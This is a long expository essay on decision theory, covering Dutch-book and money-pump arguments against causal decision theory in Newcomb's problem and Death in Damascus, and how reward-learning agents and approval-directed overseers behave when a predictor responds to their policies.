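If the agent isn't certain, whether the Dutch book succeeds depends on the reason for its uncertainty. Suppose the agent always tries to two-box, but a randomising device makes it one-box in 1% of rounds as exploration, and the predictor foresees the device with 90% accuracy. In 99% of rounds, the agent two-boxes and sells the contract for $100. In the other 1%, the device takes over before the agent can sell, so the agent keeps a contract that pays $792,000 on average. After paying $200 for the contract each round, the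 agent gains an average of $7,920 + $99 − $200 = $7,819 per round from the bookmaker. The contract works like insurance against a seizure that might jerk the agent's hand towards one box, so selling it is sensible when no seizure has come.

One answer is that causal decision theory is supposed to advise every agent, including one that explores, and it would still advise selling the contract if the agent asked when one-boxing. That may show that the theory values the contract wrongly in such rounds, but it doesn't give the bookmaker a sure profit, so the objection succeeds against the Dutch book itself.

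Or suppose the agent is unsure because it may receive news before it chooses. For instance, it may have a 1% chance of learning of a heavy fine for taking the second box. If that happens, it will become confident that it will one-box and raise its probability for a full box to about 0.9. The contract is then worth about $792,000 even on the causal calculation, so the agent keeps it. The bookmaker could rewrite the contract to refer to the agent's causal expectation at the moment of choice. But then an agent that knows it will follow its causal expectations has no reason to pay for a contract on an act that it will take only if the act looks best at that time.

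The remaining case is an agent that can't work out its own decision in advance, just as a program may be unable to compute its output before it acts. If such an agent always ends up two-boxing, its 1% is a mistake about itself, and the bookmaker profits from it. He isn't cheating, because he knows no more than the agent does. Still, an agent with limited computing power will lose some such bets whatever its decision theory, and the standard used for logical inductors rules out only unlimited losses. Under that standard, the agent could keep a large gap between its two expectations for an act it seldom takes, provided its probability for the act falls fast enough.

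A farsighted agent might have a reason to keep that probability up. If its two expectations for an act differ widely and it has no reason to fear a disaster, it can learn a lot by trying the act. But a causal agent that is sure of its causal graph will conclude that any full boxes it finds were already full, so only an agent willing to revise its causal model can learn from the experiment.

The argument is more damaging in Damascus, where deliberation ends with each city at 50%. Suppose the man can attach a side bet to his choice of city that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. His causal calculation gives him an even chance of surviving, so the bet seems to be worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and he takes it. Once he sets out, a bookmaker offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now thinks he has only a one in ten chance of surviving, so he expects the promise to cost him 0.3 and he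 accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

He could foresee all this, but the second offer will come whether or not he takes the first bet, so foresight gives him no causal reason to refuse the first. His uncertainty arises because both cities remain options at the end of his deliberation, not because of a mistake or a device that overrides his decision. He would be safe from exploitation only if he tossed a coin that Death couldn't foresee. His chance of surviving would then be one in two even after he set out, and he would turn the second offer down.

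### Bets that change the choice

A large contract on one-boxing might also give the agent a reason to one-box, and the contract in the example is large enough to do this. If the agent's probability of one-boxing rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of a full box rises to 0.116 and the contract gains a causal value of $8,000 when the agent one-boxes. This outweighs the $1,000 in the clear box, so the agent leans towards one-boxing, which raises the contract's value further. The bookmaker could end up owing a large sum.

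He can avoid this by dividing every payment by a thousand. The contract is then worth $7.92 beforehand, and the agent buys it for 20 cents and sells it back for 10. Even if the agent became certain that it would one-box, the contract would be worth only $792, less than the $1,000 the agent would gain from the clear box. The smaller contract therefore never makes one-boxing the better choice. Small bets could still make one option better than another when the two are exactly tied, so this answer is less secure in Damascus.

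Some defenders reply that the agent reasonably revises its view, because when it considers one-boxing during the choice, it has information it lacked when it bought the contract, namely that it will one-box. This reply fails because the agent observes nothing between the two offers, and considering an act isn't learning that the act will happen. Even new information wouldn't justify the purchase. Someone who bets on rain may sensibly sell the bet after seeing a better forecast, but she shouldn't have bought it if she knew she would sell at a loss whatever the forecast.

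Another reply is that causal decision theory covers how agents should choose, not what they should believe. That is true, and the agent's beliefs may be consistent throughout. But selling the contract is a choice, and the agent makes it as part of choosing its boxes. If the bookmaker waited until the agent had finished one-boxing, the agent would value the contract at $792,000 and refuse to sell it for $100.

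### A seller with two boxes

The next argument doesn't depend on a contract about the agent's own expectations. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about how much money he can expect on average, and he has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

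Whichever box the causal agent buys, it contains money only 25% of the time. He pays $1 for an expected $0.75, so he loses 25 cents on average. An evidential agent would decline to buy a box.

The causal agent treats the probability that each box is full as independent of his choice. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a probability of at least 0.5 of being full. By his causal calculation, that box contains at least $1.50 on average and buying it gains him at least 50 cents on average, so he buys it.

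Suppose he has bought 100 boxes, spending $100 and receiving about $75. As soon as he pays for the next box, he will agree with the seller that it is probably empty. He has learned the pattern, but he does not use it when he compares the boxes.

One such purchase loses money only on average, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows the rules but can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by declining both offers.

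On Monday, the buyer uses his record to predict his future purchase, as he would any other event, and pays for protection against it. An agent that followed evidential decision theory on Monday but expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay. The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer, since a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without letting her look inside.

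### Coins, plans and cautious buyers

The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer only slightly better than chance. The buyer always takes one of the two boxes, so a random guess is right half the time, and any improvement on that is enough. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. The buyer's causal expected gain is then at least 5 cents, while the seller gains about 5.5 cents on average. As an example of better-than-chance prediction, Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program is easier to predict than a person, because a seller with its source code can run it.

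The buyer could protect himself by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't foresee. He would then find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. However, causal decision theory never strictly favors tossing the coin. When the boxes look equally good, it allows him to toss the coin or simply take the first box in alphabetical order.

The seller can also punish coin tossing by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing would then cause him to lose his dollar, so he chooses without the coin and is as predictable as before. Leaving both boxes empty whenever she *predicts* a coin toss would be less effective, because a buyer who thought she had probably predicted one would expect two empty boxes and keep his money.

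Without the coin, requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because no option still looks best once the buyer has settled on it. If he settles on box 1, he will think that box 2 is probably full, and if he settles on box 2, he will think that box 1 is probably full. If he settles on buying nothing, he will think that both are probably full.

The buyer could instead judge whole plans from Monday's standpoint and stick to the best one. Buying nothing on either day is better than paying 20 cents, so he avoids the sure loss. But the original offer involves only one decision, and he still buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also doubt that such a rule can specify when the planning should start. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If it follows the plan it would have wanted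 to commit to before its first decision, it one-boxes. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan and it would two-box, though the peppermint seems irrelevant to the problem.

Another modification keeps two-boxing and still avoids the loss. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities for what the boxes contain, rather than one, and judges each purchase by the least favourable set. Under one set box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 is, so both purchases look bad and he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still two-boxes, because two boxes pay $1,000 more under every set. However, he no longer maximises expected utility under a single set of probabilities, and he may refuse both of two bets even though one of them must win.

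Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* makes a related suggestion about the Frustrater, an earlier case in which a predictor tries to put the prize where the agent won't look. Causal agents who prefer a safe option there can treat that preference as ordinary risk aversion, or reject the intuition behind it if they think risk aversion is irrational. Someone averse to risk might likewise refuse to stake $1 on an apparently even chance of $3. But the buyer in this offer is risk-neutral by stipulation, so risk aversion doesn't explain why he should refuse.

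Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the single offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory. Their case is strong for predictable agents, because the buyer loses money even when he has the correct causal graph and knows how accurate the seller is. A defender can still insist that the buyer chooses the best available option, since he believes one of the boxes is at least as likely to be full as empty. But the defender must then accept that by repeatedly choosing this way, the buyer loses money he knew how to keep.

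### Two choices in a row

Arif Ahmed makes a similar objection in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In his case Psycho Insurance, an agent may press a button. Pressing costs it $1 if a reliable predictor expected it to press, and pays it $1 if the predictor expected it not to. Afterwards, before it learns the outcome, the agent may bet that the prediction was right. The bet pays 50 cents if the prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong.

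| | Predictor expected pressing | Predictor expected no pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent has acted, it trusts the predictor and takes the bet. It knows this in advance, so when deciding whether to press the button, it compares the first and third rows. If it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to press, pressing has the higher causal expectation. It then presses, takes the bet and is certain to lose 50 cents. *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) traces such losses to the idea that agents have a special view of their own acts, in which the evidential links that observers see are invisible or irrelevant. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores what an act is evidence of while choosing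 it, but uses the same evidence for its next decision.

Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that the agent shouldn't keep its initial probability. If it updates as it deliberates, as the deliberational theories require, it can settle on pressing, on not pressing, or on even odds between the two, which are worth −$0.50, $0.50 and $0 respectively. Schwarz favours a version of causal decision theory that tells the agent to settle on the best of the three, so it doesn't press and gains $0.50. A version that allows any stable choice may still permit the loss, though Schwarz doubts it, because an agent that imagined not pressing might also imagine that it would then distrust the predictor and decline the bet.

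The reply works for Psycho Insurance, but not for the seller's two boxes, where the buyer has no stable option. It also gives little help in a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle (B after A, C after B, A after C). A reliable predictor has forecast which box the agent will end up with. She left that box empty, put $100 in the next box in the cycle, and in the one after that put a bill charging the agent $100.

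Suppose the agent has picked A, and let *x* be its probability that the predictor expected it to keep A and not switch to B. Keeping A has a causal expectation of 100*x* − 100 dollars, and switching has one of 100*x* − 60. Switching is better by $40 whatever *x* is, so further deliberation won't change the agent's mind. It pays $60 to switch and, if the predictor is right, finds an empty box. An agent of the kind that keeps its first box would also find an empty box if the predictor were right, but it wouldn't have paid anything.

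Gallow raised this case in a discussion of Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. Schwarz answered that an agent should not switch if it had picked its box at random and hadn't seen which one it got, but found the case worrying if the predictor could foresee how the agent's indecision would end. Gallow admits that the losses look damning, but thinks causal decision theorists can avoid the inconsistency with a better account of when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

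A broader defence is that an agent controls only its present choice. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* compares an agent's later choices to another person's. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent may have chosen correctly each time even if it knows that a different pair of choices would have paid more.

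This is a fair answer to the demand that a series of choices should always be the best available series. It also explains why the buyer pays on Monday, because he can't control what he will do on Tuesday. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that nothing relevant happens between those two days. An agent that wants to commit to one-boxing before the predictor's scan, but two-boxes afterwards, has lost its influence over the box by then. The buyer has no influence over the seller's boxes on either day. The defence also doesn't apply to the original offer, where the buyer makes only one choice.

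### Evidential agents and agreement between the expectations

An evidential agent leaves the guessing game, sits out matching pennies and declines the seller's boxes. The bookmaker from 2020 can't trade with it either, since the agent has only one expectation for each act. In problems where the payoffs depend only on the acts it actually takes, an evidential agent has no reason to wish it would choose differently later. Its current expectation from a later choice equals the value the choice will have at that point, weighted by the probability of getting there.

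This stops being true when a predictor responds to what the agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Before looking, the agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing, because the commitment is evidence of a full box. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore don't count every inconsistency over time against a theory. Conitzer had already published a Dutch book against evidential agents in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman may wake more than once but can't remember waking before.

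Evidential agents also do badly in other sequences of choices. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes one in which they predictably do worse than causal agents, and remarks that almost any pair of theories allows such cases. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the assumptions that make evidential and causal decision theory inconsistent over time, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem. A sure loss in one specially built game therefore can't settle which theory is right, though it does show what an agent loses in that game by following the theory.

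The Dutch book with the contract shows that an agent's causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act it might really take, which is a narrower conclusion than that the agent should follow evidential decision theory. abramdemski sees a similar argument in the Gibbard-Harper collapse lemma, which Fusco used to show that Egan's rule amounts to the evidential calculation. An agent can bring its expectations into agreement in two ways. It could add an arrow from its choice to the forecast, which raises its causal expectation for one-boxing to $900,000. Or it could learn its own disposition, as in the 2,000 rounds with the hidden coin, so that the evidential calculation also favours two-boxing. The bookmaker can't exploit either agent, though the first one-boxes and the second two-boxes.

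For the same reason, the bookmaker can exploit some one-boxers. Suppose the predictor reads only a disposition that the agent also knows. A functional agent may still think that choosing differently would have changed the forecast, even though its act gives it no new evidence about what is in the box. If it also gives both acts a positive probability, its expectations differ from the evidential ones, and the bookmaker can sell it a contract.

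An agent may even have a reason to keep a separate causal expectation that agrees with its evidential one. In the Troll Bridge puzzle, a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of an inconsistency in the agent's logic. An agent that reasons directly from "if I cross" can prove, by a self-referential argument, that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it doesn't cross, even though its logic is sound. An agent with separate causal expectations can reject that proof as a guide to what crossing would cause. It then crosses safely, and its causal and evidential expectations for crossing still agree.

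## Proofs and simulations of reward learners facing a predictor

The agents in the betting arguments worked out what each act would cause and what it would indicate. Many learning programs do neither. They average the rewards that followed each act and mostly repeat the act with the best average. They have no causal graph in which to cut an arrow. In the record of 200 rounds, one-boxing averaged $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Those averages favor one-boxing, but whether such a program learns to one-box depends on what the predictor reads and what the program scores.

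### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and its record shows fewer accidents but slightly longer trips on careful days. Then thousands of these cars go on sale, all of them careful. Other drivers learn that the cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, so careful driving turns out slower and less safe than the record suggested. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying cautious automated cars on real roads.

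Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, usually assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's acts. Bell and colleagues let rewards and later states depend on the agent's policy too, and call such an environment a Newcomblike decision process. In the simplest case there is only one state, so the agent faces the same choice every round, and its reward depends on its act and on the policy it drew the act from.

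Their version of Newcomb's problem is of this simple kind. The clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability *p* with which the agent one-boxes, but not which act the agent will draw, and it fills the opaque box with probability *p*. One-boxing is therefore worth 10*p* and two-boxing 5 + 10*p*. The policy as a whole earns

*p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*) · (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*

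| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to one-box every time, but two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in every row, including the row for that policy.

### Where a value learner can settle

A value learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each act is worth. After it takes act *a* and receives reward *r*, it updates the estimate:

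Q(a) ← (1 − η) · Q(a) + η · *r*

The learning rate η sets how much the latest reward counts. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate Q(a), but explores with a small probability ε. A softmax learner gives each act a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β). At a high temperature β it chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the act with the highest estimate.

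Bell and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns learners whose policy converges. It assumes that the share of rounds in which the learner chooses acts that look clearly worse than the best one shrinks to zero, and that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, the policy it converges to must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every act the learner still takes is among the best available when the environment responds to that policy.

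To prove this, suppose the learner settles on a policy under which some act is worse than the best one by an amount δ. The learner's estimates become accurate, so from some point on the act's estimated value is at least δ/2 below the best act's. The probability that the learner takes the act then falls to zero, so the final policy doesn't include it.

One-boxing always averages 5 less than two-boxing, so the only strongly ratifiable policy in this Newcomb's problem is to two-box every time. A learner that starts by choosing each option half the time averages 5 from one-boxing and 10 from two-boxing, so it begins to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers both averages but leaves the gap between them. From this starting point, one-boxing never averages more than 5 and two-boxing never averages less, so only luck could move the learner back towards one-boxing.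 It ends up earning 5 a round, when it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

The learner has arrived at the causal decision theorist's choice without any idea that a predictor exists. It has not learned a link and then cut it. A little calculus shows what its estimates miss. If the policy shifts slightly towards one-boxing, its earnings change at the rate

[10*p* − (5 + 10*p*)] + [*p* · 10 + (1 − *p*) · 10] = −5 + 10 = 5

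The first bracket compares the two acts while the policy stays the same, and the second is the gain from the predictor's response to the new policy. A learner that scores acts responds only to the first. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly, for later work. These learners don't automatically do better. The textbook version raises the probability of an act in proportion to the reward that followed it, so on average it also follows the −5.

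However, an evidential agent that knew its own *p* and was choosing a single act would also two-box, as LIEDT learned to do, so this behaviour isn't unique to causal agents.

Settling on a ratifiable policy can lose a learner much more reward than it does here. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first of two acts always yields 1 more than the second, but the reward for both is reduced by 100(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the probability of taking the first act. The best policy is to take the first act 50.5% of the time, which yields about 0.5 on average. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which yields −24.

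A learner that stops exploring may avoid this outcome. Theorem 5 drops the assumption that estimates become accurate for acts the learner has given up. The policy the learner settles on then only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing. Suppose a learner starts with both estimates at zero, happens to one-box first, and never explores. It receives 10 every round and never finds out that two-boxing would have earned it 15. It still earns twice as much as a learner that explored thoroughly and settled on two-boxing.

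Theorem 3 guarantees that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. The proof assigns to each policy the set of policies that use only the best acts against it, and applies a fixed-point theorem to show that some policy belongs to its own set. Without continuity, such a policy may not exist. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the man is at least 50% likely to stay there, and to Aleppo otherwise. Then only Aleppo is safe if the man's probability of staying is 50% or more, and only Damascus is safe if it is lower, so no policy is strongly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think that continuity is realistic, because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the probabilities by running the code many times.

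### Learners that never settle

A learner may never reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner never does this because it always chooses the city with the higher estimated value more often. Suppose it explores in one round out of ten and Death reads its policy. While the learner favours Damascus, Death is there 90% of the time, so staying is worth 1 and going to Aleppo is worth 9. The learner's estimate for Aleppo soon becomes higher and it switches to favouring Aleppo, but Death is then in Aleppo 90% of the time. Over many rounds the learner may visit the two cities equally often, but it earns only 1.8 a round, compared with 5 for choosing by a fair coin toss.

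In Newcomb's problem, failing to settle can be an advantage. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores in one round out of ten, gives all its past rewards equal weight, and has favoured one-boxing for 1,000 rounds. Ignoring luck, its 900 one-boxings have averaged 9 and its 100 exploratory two-boxings have averaged 14. It starts to favour two-boxing, the predictor detects the change, and two-boxing now brings only 6. After about 200 such rounds, the average for two-boxing has fallen to 8.8. The average for one-boxing is still slightly higher, because the learner has hardly one-boxed since the change, so it goes back to one-boxing.

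In the long run, this learner favours one-boxing in about 83% of rounds and earns about 8.8 a round. If it explores only once in a hundred rounds, it favours one-boxing in about 99%. But if it had favoured two-boxing for the first 1,000 rounds, two-boxing would have averaged 6 and one-boxing 1, and the learner would have kept two-boxing.

Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because the learner's policy keeps switching. The learner does well because of a statistical error. Its high average for one-boxing comes from rounds in which the prediction was one-boxing, while its average for two-boxing mixes those rounds with others. A learner that correctly compared only rounds with the same policy would two-box. The outcome therefore depends on how the learner weights old rewards and where it starts, neither of which is a principle of decision theory.

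Softmax learners can mix their acts evenly, but they don't always settle either. For Theorem 6, Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three acts, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy gives each act a probability of one third. Near that policy, an act's reward rises with its own probability. If chance makes one act look slightly better, the learner takes it more often, which raises its reward and makes it look better still. As the temperature falls, ever smaller differences between the estimates produce the same difference in probabilities. Any small imbalance therefore grows, and the learner can't settle at one third each. Since no other policy is ratifiable, its policy almost surely never converges.

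Bell and colleagues' simulations show both outcomes. In one game, they changed Death in Damascus so that a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still receives 5. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is also the best policy and earns about 6.7. They tested a softmax learner at many cooling speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each speed. They counted a run as successful if the final estimated reward for Aleppo was at least 5.5, since a learner that always goes there gets 5. The learner reliably found the mixed policy if it cooled slowly enough.

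The other game was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The best policy is to play the same move every time, because the opponent then does too and every round is a draw. The only ratifiable policy, an even mix of the three moves, is the worst one and loses 3 points a round on average. In five runs each, a softmax learner and an ε-greedy learner kept drifting from move to move, and the ε-greedy learner's cycles grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner ever converges in this game.

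### The same prizes with a different predictor

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) imagine two underwater robots that can't communicate, at two leaking oil wells. If both make repairs, each loses 2,000. If only one does, it suffers heavy damage and loses 4,000, while the other loses 1,000. If neither does, each loses 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since leaving the leak alone saves a robot 1,000 whatever the other does.

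Meyer and colleagues turned it into a Newcomb problem by replacing the second robot's choice with a forecast that is right with a fixed probability. They ran two ε-greedy learners for 10,000 rounds, averaging over 50 runs. One updated its estimates with a standard method called SARSA, and the other used the average payout of each act. Both learned to repair, which corresponds to one-boxing, when the forecast was right much more than 75% of the time, and not to repair when it was right much less often. Close to 75%, the SARSA learner chose roughly at random.

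Adding 4,000 to each of the robot's four payoffs and dividing the results by 200 gives 10, 0, 15 and 5, the prizes in Bell and colleagues' game. The learners are also of the same general type. The two games differ only in what the predictor responds to.

| | Predictor reads the policy | Predictor foresees the act with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing pays | 10*p* | 9 |
| Two-boxing pays | 5 + 10*p* | 6 |

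A footnote in Bell and colleagues' paper accounts for the difference, though they don't discuss the robots. If the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, even when the agent tries to randomise, each act has a fixed average reward that doesn't depend on the policy. The problem is then an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. At accuracy *c*, the average reward is 10*c* for one-boxing and 15 − 10*c* for two-boxing, so they are equal at *c* = 0.75. A value learner that explores enough will find the better act without being able to tell whether the other player predicted its act or waited for its announcement.

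Meyer and colleagues also tested learners against a partner whose behaviour did not depend on theirs. Learners whose reward was based only on their own losses learned not to repair, while those whose reward was based on the sum of both robots' losses learned to repair.

Bell and colleagues think a predictor that reads the policy is more realistic for artificial agents. A program's source code reveals the probability of each act, but not necessarily which act the program will choose. If the predictor also knows the random seed, it can foresee the act, and the robots' result applies.

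### Keeping score of policies

The law of effect holds that an agent repeats what has worked. According to Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (2018), a learner that follows this rule in a series of similar Newcomb problems ends up choosing as an evidential decision theorist would. He calls the result trivial to prove. The average reward that followed an act in similar past cases estimates E(U | a), the expected utility given that act, so a learner that picks the act with the highest average picks the one with the highest estimated E(U | a).

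This is compatible with a value learner that two-boxes, because the two learners assign values to different things. Bell and colleagues say the earlier work, including Oesterheld's, studies learners that assign values directly to whatever they choose, often whole policies. Bell and colleagues' own learners follow a policy but assign values to the acts they draw from it. A learner in their Newcomb game that one-boxes for 100 rounds, two-boxes for the next 100, and compares the two blocks sees averages of 10 and 5 respectively and becomes a one-boxer. This comparison captures the predictor's response, which the value learner's estimates left out.

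Both learners do what has worked, but that rule alone doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because someone still has to decide whether the act or the policy worked. A designer who expects predictors to read policies has a good reason to score policies, though the agent then has far more options to try. Even with two acts, there is a policy for every probability of choosing the first one. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that learn to predict a policy's reward from a description of it, which could spare the agent from trying each one, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how practical this is.

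### When an overseer gives the reward

So far, the reward has been the money itself. In practice, an overseer, either a person or another program, often assigns the reward and may apply a different decision theory to Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory then determines the agent's behaviour. He assumes that the agent already has its beliefs and aims only for a high reward, and that the overseer rewards each choice according to the utility the overseer expects from it.

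Suppose a predictor with 90% accuracy fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the overseer watches the agent count its money. Because she knows how much the agent got, she gives the same score whether she follows evidential or causal decision theory. The agent's own decision theory then determines its choice, so a causal agent two-boxes and an evidential agent one-boxes.

Now suppose that someone invests the money out of sight, so the overseer learns only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer awards 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. A causal overseer who thinks the box was as likely to be full as empty awards 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. The act causes the score, so causal and evidential agents alike one-box for the evidential overseer and two-box for the causal one. A value learner would do the same, since each act always brings the same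 score from a given overseer.

A causal overseer must here either award scores she believes are inaccurate or accept choices she thinks are wrong. Once the agent has one-boxed, she agrees that it probably got the million, so her honest estimate is 900,000. But awarding honest estimates teaches the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have her award the score before she sees the results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the learning. If the overseer considers both the act and its results, designers must ensure that her decision theory matches the agent's.

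### Testing hypotheses by their promises

Value learners can fail because they trust estimates that stop being true once they act on them. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard that addresses this problem. Their agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it chooses an act and estimates the reward it will get, consulting a list of hypotheses that each pair a recommended act with an estimate of its reward. The theory assigns no reward to acts the agent didn't take, so it doesn't need to specify what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

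The agent has to meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only on the strength of tests. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's test record is the sum of

reward received − reward promised

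over these rounds, and it must fall without limit if the agent is to go on rejecting the hypothesis. An agent that took $5 forever because it feared the $10 would fail the second requirement. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" would keep promising more, and every test would bear it out.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the standard with an offer that resembles the seller's two boxes. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its own program would know which option it was going to choose. If it knew it would choose the first, it would also know that the second paid 1, and would choose the second instead. If it knew it would choose the second, it would know that the first paid more, and would choose the first. Either choice contradicts what the agent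 knew, so no such agent exists.

An agent that meets the new standard learns to take the first option. The hypothesis "take the first option and get 0.5" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually stay at 0.5 or above. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.5 on average, which requires taking the first option in nearly every round. A rival hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 from the second option is also tested, but each test yields 0, so its record gets worse by 1 every time. These tests have to continue forever, though they can become so rare that their effect on the average reward goes to zero.

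The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the agent's acts with 90% accuracy, including those it takes as tests. Suppose Bell and colleagues' prizes are scaled to fit between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises slightly less than the equivalent of 9. One-boxing will bring at least that much on average, so the agent must earn about that much too. Two-boxing brings only 6, so the agent has to one-box in nearly every round, and it needs no causal model to do so. An agent that meets the standard also avoids Dutch books in the limit if it always has an option that guarantees no loss, because it learns to earn at least as much as that option guarantees.

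The standard constrains behavior much less when two of these agents play each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can converge to any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself. In a series of prisoner's dilemmas, they may learn to stay silent together, even though each agent tries only to do well in the current round. They may also learn to confess, which meets the standard too. The standard's guarantees concern the long run, so they don't determine what an agent should do the first time it meets a predictor.

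### Worst-case planning over policies

Infra-Bayesian agents take another approach to environments that respond to the agent's policy. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible environment and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead leave some probabilities unspecified, for example by assuming only that a slot machine's arm pays out between 30% and 70% of the time. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among the possibilities it allows.

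*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper, simulated an agent of this kind. The agent one-boxed once the predictor's accuracy exceeded about 55%. The clear box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing, so at 90% accuracy always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes.

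The agent had nothing to learn in this experiment, because its programmers gave it the table of prizes and the predictor's accuracy. It compared a list of candidate policies and picked the best. The worst-case rule had no effect, since the agent already knew how its environment worked. The result therefore shows that an agent that evaluates policies will one-box once it knows how the predictor works, which the formula 5 + 5*p* already implies for Bell and colleagues' version. It doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent would discover the predictor from its own record.

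Another experiment in the same paper does involve learning, but has no predictor. One of two arms gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent initially gave risk only a 1% probability, its catastrophe rate was 65% and its median regret about 610, compared with 4% and about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct initial belief did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. All of these problems are small and have a single state, and the program can handle only finitely many outcomes and a short list of hypotheses.

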